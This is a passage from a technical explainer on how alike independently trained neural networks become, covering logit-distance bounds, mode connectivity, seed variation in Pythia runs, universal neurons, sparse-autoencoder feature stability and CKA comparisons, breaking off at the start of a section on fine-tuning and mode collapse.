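Similar predictions can guarantee similar representations if the distance between predictions gives enough weight to unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes such a distance, which compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across texts and across tokens. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2.

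A simpler distance followed a year later. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores (logits) directly, after subtracting each model's average score for the text. The squared logit distance D² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' scores, averaged over texts. They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (d × μ)

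where μ measures how much one model's scores vary in the weakest of the d directions they use. A small logit distance therefore forces the context vectors to be close to linear maps of each other, provided that the scores vary enough in every direction. In the compass example, D² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the right-hand side is 0 for every ρ and the formula correctly gives no guarantee. The logit distance itself grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ rises from 3 to 10, although the KL divergence almost vanishes.

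A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if both models give every token at least some minimum probability τ:

D² ≤ [4 × (log τ)² / τ] × KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00002, so the KL divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that D² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound's dependence on τ cannot be much improved.

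The choice of distance had a large effect when the researchers trained a student network to copy the predictions of a teacher network. The networks classified generated images of birds, and they tested whether a linear classifier could also identify an attribute, such as crest colour, from the context vectors.

| Network | Correct species | Correct attribute | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
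|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 3%. The student trained on KL divergence therefore learned to name the birds as well as the teacher but lost nearly all of this extra information. The teacher had learned the attributes from separate labels, which probably made the difference larger. Matching the scores of unlikely labels also does harm if those scores are mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models.

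Normally trained networks often have more similar representations than these guarantees require. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations and made more similar predictions, as measured by the stricter distance. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may lead networks to similar solutions. Since a low loss does not guarantee that large models converge, convergence would then depend on which solutions training favours, as Huh and colleagues also suppose.

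### Straight paths between two sets of weights

Researchers can also compare two models by mixing their weights, as Juneja and colleagues did with fine-tuned BERT models. Mixing the weights in every proportion gives a straight path from one model to the other. If the loss stays low along the whole path, the models have linear mode connectivity. Curved low-loss paths are much less informative, because researchers have found them between nearly any two solutions in small image networks.

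The earlier two-unit network shows why the order of the hidden units matters when we average weights. The network and its reordered copy both gave an output of 3 for the input (3, 1). If we average their weights without matching the units, both units get the incoming weights (1, 0.5) and the outgoing weight 1.5. The output for the same input is then 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5. If we first put the units in the same order, the average is the original network and the output is 3 again.

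In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained from different initial weights can generally be joined by a low-loss straight path once their hidden units are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture in 2023 with Git Re-Basin, a family of methods that pair up the units of two networks. But according to *BUMP* (2026), these methods succeeded only with networks that used layer normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation and to networks without normalisation. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that matching works better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones.

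Matching two transformers takes more than reordering, because one can also rotate their residual stream or change their attention weights without changing their output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for reorderings, rotations and other invertible maps. They found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained vision transformers. The study of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many parallel feed-forward networks, presents a matching method for that design. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that low-barrier straight paths are typically absent between raw weights but often appear once researchers account for symmetries.

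These results are evidence that different seeds do not always lead to isolated solutions, at least for models like GPT-2. They do not show that the models are the same apart from symmetry. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so two models could differ on rare inputs without creating a noticeable barrier. A remaining barrier is not conclusive either, since a better matching might remove it.

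### State machines with the same behaviour

Equal predictions constrain the context vector at each point in a text, but not how a model updates its internal state as it reads. Cifuentes studies such updates in abstract machines with hidden states. Similar behaviour guarantees similar structure only in restricted classes of these machines.

One of these classes is linear machines. The state of a linear machine is a vector, and each input-output pair has a fixed matrix that multiplies it. The numbers in the state may be negative, so they need not be probabilities. The smallest linear machine for a given behaviour can be found from a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future, given the inputs. The machine needs as many coordinates as the table has linearly independent rows. A machine that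 alternates between printing 0 and 1 needs two, because its future output depends only on which of them comes next.

If two of these smallest linear machines have the same behaviour, they differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, much like the context vectors of two models with equal predictions. Cifuentes proves that this also holds approximately if the table has finitely many independent rows. For sufficiently small changes in behaviour, the error in matching the machines grows at most in proportion to the change. Under some further assumptions, a similar result holds for predictive machines, in which the current state, input and output together determine the next state.

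Cifuentes cites experiments that found structure of the predictive kind in trained neural networks, but knows of none that found the linear kind.

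## How far training runs that differ only by chance end up alike

The theorems about equal predictions don't establish how close real models' predictions are to equal. Researchers can test this by repeating a pretraining run with the same corpus, architecture and size, changing only the random seed.

### Collections of repeated runs

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) presents 25 versions of BERT-Base that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues produced a similar collection of models that, like most current LLMs, predict the next token. They added nine training runs at each of five sizes to Pythia, a family of open models, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens of English text and saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages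 of training. The random seed determined a run's initial weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences.

| Collection | Parameters | Runs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | yes |
| GPT-2 runs of the Mistral project | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | yes |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 at each size | yes |
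| DataDecide | 1 billion, and some smaller | 3 on each of 25 corpora | yes |
| Llama-2 runs by Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | no |

### What stays the same from run to run

On multiple-choice tests, PolyPythias models of the same size generally had similar accuracy, but they agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

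Agreement between runs, corrected for chance (κ), was about 0.5 from around step 10,000 of 143,000 until the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they gave the same answer to 62.5%, so two equally accurate runs could disagree on more than a third. κ was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong default answer.

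They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic from a model's activations. Across seven such tasks, probes did about equally well whichever seed the model was trained with. In every run, most of this information appeared between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. Each model had its own probes, so the runs may still arrange the information differently.

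Measures of gender bias varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models, but D'Amour and colleagues treated similar variation in BERT as real.

Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and they ended with lower accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers fell back to an earlier one. The outliers left the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. But the method could reliably predict final accuracy only from about step 120,000, too late to save much computation.

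Chance still affects scores in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) finds large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. Scores for predicting Wikipedia text and choosing plausible endings for everyday situations were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on synthetic data helps, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, although large gains on two other tests appeared with every seed. These scores don't show whether the models also differed internally.

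### Measuring the distance between runs

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. They define convergence as the negative of the average KL divergence between two seeds:

convergence = −(average of KL(p_A, p_B) over texts and pairs of seeds)

The more negative the value, the more the seeds differ.

Suppose the text so far is "The doctor checked the patient's" and only three words can follow. Model A gives "pulse" a probability of 0.70, "weight" 0.25 and "vision" 0.05. Model B also gives "pulse" 0.70 but swaps the other two. Then

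KL(p_A, p_B) = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.32

If the two models make identical predictions for a second text, the average over both texts is 0.16 and the convergence is −0.16.

Fehlauer and colleagues chose this measure because correlations can be misleading. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are almost identical. But the tiny differences between tokens' probabilities are random in each model, so the correlation between the two models' predictions is close to zero.

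### Four phases of training

Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five seeds at each of the five sizes, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The runs did not simply grow more alike during training.

| Phase | Approximate steps | What the models predict from | Predictions of different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | almost nothing, so all tokens are about equally likely | hardly change |
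| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | how common each token is | quickly become more alike |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | the first patterns in the preceding text | quickly become less alike |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | more and more of the preceding text | slowly become more alike, at least in larger models |

The first three phases together take up about 1.4% of training. In the second phase, all seeds have the same simple target, the overall token frequencies, which don't depend on the order of the data. In the third, the models begin to use context, and each seed does so differently at first.

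The models' predictions improved throughout, even while runs with different seeds diverged. This is possible because two models can both get closer to the true probabilities while erring in different directions. In the example with the doctor, suppose the true probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

| Stage | Model A | Model B | KL divergence of each model from the truth | KL divergence between the models |
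|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| First use of context | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Better use of context | 0.78, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.78, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Both models improve at every stage, but they move apart before they come back together.

Reconvergence begins at about the time induction heads form. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two coincide. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, also peaks at around step 2,000, and the researchers acknowledge that its early rise may have affected the pattern they found.

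Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Huh and colleagues argue that a likely reason is that models with nearly correct predictions have little room to differ, while small ones may settle on different approximations. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the small models' accuracy dropped late in training, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, at every size except 410 million parameters. They connect this with earlier work suggesting that the activation vectors of small models have too few dimensions for the output layer.

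### Where the seeds still disagree

Individual tokens can differ widely from the average. In Fehlauer and colleagues' examples, the KL divergence ranges from 0.01 for the word ending "ptions" to 2.87 for the capitalised fragment "LEY". Tokens in the middle of the ranking have a divergence of about 0.41, slightly more than that between the two models in the second row of the example.

Runs with different seeds agreed well on common tokens, but on rare tokens they were further apart after training than before it. They also differed more on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) than on function words such as "the", "she" and "must". Function words are usually common, which could by itself explain the second result, but both results held in a regression that included frequency and part of speech. Among verbs, the runs remained further apart on forms such as "running" and "taken" than on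 simple forms such as "run".

These differences fit the idea that runs agree more where the training data leaves less to chance. A rare token appears in few examples, so the initial weights and the order of the data have more influence on what a model learns about it. Grammar often allows only a few function words in a given position, while many nouns may fit where a noun is needed. Runs with different seeds also agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy to predict. Among other tokens, difficulty made little difference, so runs do not always diverge most on the hardest tokens.

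Broadly the same four phases appeared when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Fehlauer and colleagues also found the later divergence and reconvergence in the MultiBERTs, but that collection has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so it could not show the first two phases. All the text was English, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

### How small a disturbance separates two runs

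A new seed changes every initial weight, but a much smaller change can make training runs differ nearly as much. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 copies of a small image classifier for each source of randomness, varying only that source. They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

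| What differed between runs | Image classifier: different answers | Small language model: different answers |
|---|---|---|
| All initial weights | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% | 17.7% |

In one pair of image classifiers, such a change made accuracy differ by 0.2 points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 points after three. Both ended up about 90% accurate, although they were different networks. The effect was practically absent in linear models but appeared with just one hidden layer. The language model was a small recurrent network, not a transformer.

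In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated when this sensitivity ends. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the weights of one copy, and then continued training both with the same data and the same random choices. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a loss barrier between the final networks. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower rise in the learning rate made training more stable but did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

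Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units. Earlier and larger disturbances also produced less similar representations, as measured by a version of CKA.

Summers and Dinneen found that the effect of chance declined much more gradually. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, their networks' final accuracy varied nearly as much as when they introduced it at the start. But they let the random choices differ for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Networks with no barrier between them can still answer individual questions differently, so chance can keep affecting a network's answers after it has stopped affecting which basin the network reaches.

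The point in LLM pretraining at which a small disturbance stops mattering is unknown, because Kwok and colleagues tested language models only during fine-tuning. The four phases of the PolyPythias runs cannot be used to locate it either, because those runs received their data in different orders throughout.

Similar scores can reveal little about how alike two models are, even when both were trained with the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated training runs of language models with up to 720 million parameters under the same nominal seed, and the results differed from the originals by at most 0.0029. But when Chang and colleagues repeated a one-billion-parameter run with its original seed, the jailbreaks that the new models refused differed from those the original refused almost as much as when the seed was changed.

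### A layout that recurs across seeds

Some large-scale structure does recur. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention. They measured how each of its 16 attention heads affects the prediction of particular tokens. The method makes many small changes to one head's weights and records two losses, one for the token in question and one for text in general. If changes that harm predictions in general also harm this one more than average, the head helps to predict the token. If they make it more probable, the head normally suppresses it. The resulting number is the head's susceptibility for that token:

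susceptibility = −Cov(change in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

A negative value means the head supports the prediction. Each token in its context has 16 numbers, one for each head. Wang and colleagues plotted these with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two or three dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together where possible.

In all four seeds, the tokens formed a long, thin shape, with the same kinds of token in similar places. A token's position along the length reflected whether the heads in general supported or suppressed it. The width separated word endings from repeated sequences that induction heads can predict. Spaces that followed other spaces formed a "spacing fin" sticking out from the body. The seeds shared this large-scale layout even though they used different heads for tasks such as induction.

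The seeds did not all reach this layout in the same way. During training, a cluster of spaces broke away from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4, and Wang and colleagues do not know why. They judged the similarity mainly from UMAP plots, which can distort large distances. Part of the layout may come from how the model splits text into tokens, since its small vocabulary makes separate space tokens unusually common. The result is good evidence that seeds can share an overall organisation, but only for a very small model without feed-forward layers.

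*Logic Before Language* (2026) also found a regularity when it used CKA to compare each layer of a model with that model's other layers. After 10 billion tokens, the pattern of scores was very similar across three seeds. Some layers had been trained on formal logic before the language training began, which may have made the seeds more alike. Because each score compares layers within a single model, two models could have the same pattern of scores but represent individual inputs differently.

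### What this suggests about frontier models

As of October 2026, there is no known public set of repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 150,000 hours for the whole set. A single pretraining run of a frontier model requires far more.

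If the trend in the PolyPythias models continues, two runs of a frontier model should make more similar predictions than two runs of a small one. But that trend comes from one corpus and five model sizes, the largest only 29 times the smallest. It is also based on an average over ordinary text. In small models, seeds differed most on rare words and names, which have little effect on that average. A much larger corpus contains more examples of each rare word, which should help runs agree on those words, but it also contains many more words and facts that occur only a few times.

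Models that make very similar predictions might still differ internally. Frontier models from different companies differ in data and design as well as by chance, so they probably differ at least as much as two runs by one company.

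## Whether shared representations mean shared features and reasoning

Two models can arrange the same inputs in similar ways but use different neurons, features or steps to do so. This matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. If models don't share these parts, researchers have to start again with each model instead of using an explanation of one to help explain the next.

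In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in activation space, are the basic units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small groups that compute something together. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form "across models and tasks".

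Their evidence came from image classifiers of four different designs, which all contained curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The classifiers also contained units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such simple features are typical. They also warned that two units, such as a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies, could be highly correlated but detect different things. Researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the claim were true in its strongest form, but would have to concentrate on a few especially important models if it were mostly false.

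### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared individual neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, in five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and matched every neuron with the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

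With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match may correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four models have correlations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80, which average 0.85. If the random mixtures average 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no single cutoff is correct.

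Only 1.2% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all the others, often at a similar depth. Most universal neurons were inactive on nearly all tokens and strongly active on a few, and many had a clear meaning:

- some respond to one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron of their own
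- some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma
- some respond to the position of a token in the text, whatever the token is
- some respond to grammar, such as negation, plurals or verb forms
- some respond to a subject, such as medicine or places in Canada

Other neurons are easier to understand by their effects. Prediction neurons make a set of related tokens more probable, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons make such a set less probable. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Models can therefore have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths even though few of their individual neurons match one to one.

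*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more numerous, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off significantly worsened the models' predictions.

The GPT-2 models may share more than 1% to 4% of their features, even though only that percentage of their neurons match. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A network can also spread one feature over many neurons, and two networks may spread the same feature differently. However, the GPT-2 models had the same architecture and training data, which favoured agreement, so models from different developers would probably have fewer matching neurons.

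### Why sparse autoencoders complicate the comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features that do not line up with single neurons. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction, ĥ, as close to h as possible. In the common TopK version, σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

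Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features in different language models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar feature spaces across models, especially in the middle layers, according to Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

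But SAEs trained on the same model also differ from each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of SAE, and TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older kind. They conclude that an SAE usefully describes a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

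Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can learn different features, which confounds any comparison of two models through their SAEs. Suppose that SAEs from models A and B share 25% of their features, but two SAEs trained on model A share only 30%. Most of the mismatch between A and B would then come from the SAEs. A fair comparison needs several SAEs for each model, to show how much agreement to expect when the model is the same.

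The expected agreement also depends on the SAE's setup. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of features allowed to be active at once. They called a feature stable if both other SAEs had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction.

| k | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

The language model was the same in every row. Much of the drop at k = 256 occurred because most features in those SAEs were almost never active, but even among the active features, only about 16% were stable.

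SAEs can also make models seem more alike than they are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations. Finding an understandable feature in two models is therefore weak evidence that both learned it.

### Different features for the same region

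A feature can fail to reappear because the second SAE has nothing similar, or because it describes the same region of activation space with a different set of directions. In a three-dimensional example of the second case, the two SAEs have these features:

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| SAE B | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

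SAE A and SAE B can both rebuild the activation vector (3, 3, 0). A's features take the values 3, 3 and 0, while B's take 1, 4 and 1. No feature in A has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in B, so none of them match under a rule that requires at least 0.7, even though the two sets of features span the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, and used the 0.7 rule to count how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. Many features reappeared in almost every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

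The unstable features, those in the smaller group, differed from SAE to SAE but lay in much the same subspace. A classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable features in one SAE did almost as well on another. However, the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the width of the activation vectors, compared with 80% for the stable features.

Unstable features also mattered less. They were active less often, and their automatically generated explanations more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammar or meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions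 much more. Counting every feature equally may therefore understate how much of the important structure two SAEs share.

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single SAE. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when they used only how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features were more stable, which surprised the researchers because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives. One possible reason is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every training run must represent.

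### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so Lim and colleagues also compared when matched features were active. For k = 64 and k = 128, the typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while its correlation with the second-best match was near zero. In Pythia-70M, then, stable features are generally active on the same tokens as their matches.

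Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, went a step further and compared what happens when one removes them. The experiments used image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. Li removed a feature and measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with its match from another SAE. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, then

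output error = Σ ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ ‖δ₁‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features in each SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so the agreement was not accidental. But similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs failed even though their features were closely matched in direction and in the inputs they were set to respond to. Researchers who edit a model by removing a feature therefore cannot assume that the matching feature from another SAE will produce the same edit. All these pairs came from SAEs trained on the same model.

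### The same ability in different layers

Researchers can avoid SAEs by studying attention heads, which are parts of the model itself. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which examines how Pythia models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (meat) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They measured the distance between a model's representations of the two uses and compared these distances with people's judgements of how related the meanings were. They also looked for heads that drew information from "marinated" or "friendly" when processing "lamb".

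In the standard 14-million-parameter model, two attention heads in layer 3 began attending to the preceding adjective at about the time the model learned to separate meanings. When Rivière and Trott disabled these heads, the model became worse at separating meanings. Disabling other heads in the same layer did less harm.

Rivière and Trott then examined nine more training runs with different seeds. In every run, the ability changed sharply at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They suggest that one ability may therefore depend on different mechanisms even when the architecture and training are the same.

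But a different layer is only a modest difference in mechanism, because two models could carry out the same steps one layer apart. Similarly, the four seeds that Wang and colleagues studied had a similar overall layout but used different heads for induction. It is also uncertain whether the heads in the other nine runs have the same function, because Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the standard models. The 14-million-parameter model was also poor at the task, with its distances accounting for 15% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 60% for the best Pythia model.

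### Similarity on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models form similar representations but reason differently. They compared 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, including Qwen, Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral. The main group was 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used two more, with 70 and 72 billion, to check whether the findings held for larger models. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems, divided equally among tests of mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each problem, they recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the question, then compared these across models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are.

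Their first result concerns difficulty. They called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, and a nearest-neighbour score also showed more agreement on hard problems. If models become alike by representing the world correctly, one would expect the opposite. The difference remained when they added the two largest models, and it was greater among four base models. But it varied by subject:

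| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. To explain the other subjects, they point out that attention was more spread out on problems few models solved, which could blur the differences between models. This correlation was observed in six models and does not establish a cause.

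Usama and Chang also compared the models at different stages of computation. For each model, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly, and they treated the first layer where the probe did better than chance as the point of decision. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and it dropped by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

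The third result comes from Usama and Chang, who trained a probe on one model and found that it predicted another model's correct answers with 66% accuracy. This suggests that the models share some information about correctness. When they deleted the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, though that figure covers just the five problems, out of 800, that all 14 models had solved. On problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share this information but make little use of it.

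### Whether the design supports the conclusion

The main weakness is that Usama and Chang recorded activations only at the last token of the question, before the models wrote anything. A model that solves a multi-step mathematics problem does much of its computation while writing the solution. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the drop in CKA shrank from 0.60 to 0.52, but they still recorded the activations before the first step. The low similarity in later layers may partly reflect different opening words, since these layers prepare the next token. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the point of decision.

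That point is uncertain. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9% accuracy, so the transferred probe was only about three percentage points better. Such a probe also predicts whether the model will succeed, rather than detecting when it has chosen an answer.

The difference between hard and easy problems averages only 0.02 within the four subjects, compared with 0.067 when all problems are pooled. Some of the pooled difference may therefore arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of subjects.

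High CKA in this study is also poor evidence of anything the models learned. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models diverge from a similar starting point, but the higher score for untrained models also undermines their claim that the models agree on representations. They did not calibrate the CKA scores for chance, and with only about 200 problems in each group, the chance level may be high. Model stitching does distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, at least in image classifiers.

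The removal test has a different limitation, because the directions it deletes help predict whether an answer will be right, not which answer the model will give. A model could represent that a question is easy without needing this information to answer it. The test therefore shows that the deleted directions have little influence on the answers, but the models may still share other directions that affect the answers. A more direct test would replace the shared part of one problem's activations with that of another problem and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

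The study provides evidence that a high CKA score does not reliably indicate shared reasoning. Pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Showing that the models reason differently would require comparing the steps they take, as the clock-arithmetic experiments did for very small networks.

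## How fine-tuning narrows what models say

Fine-tuned language models usually give less varied answers than the base models they came from. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model keeps giving nearly the same answer although many others would be equally good. For example, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

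This narrowing concerns outputs, and whether the alternatives survive inside the model is a separate question.

### How a small difference in reward becomes a dominant answer

Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high reward more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the KL divergence, the measure Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare seeds. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

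average reward under π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

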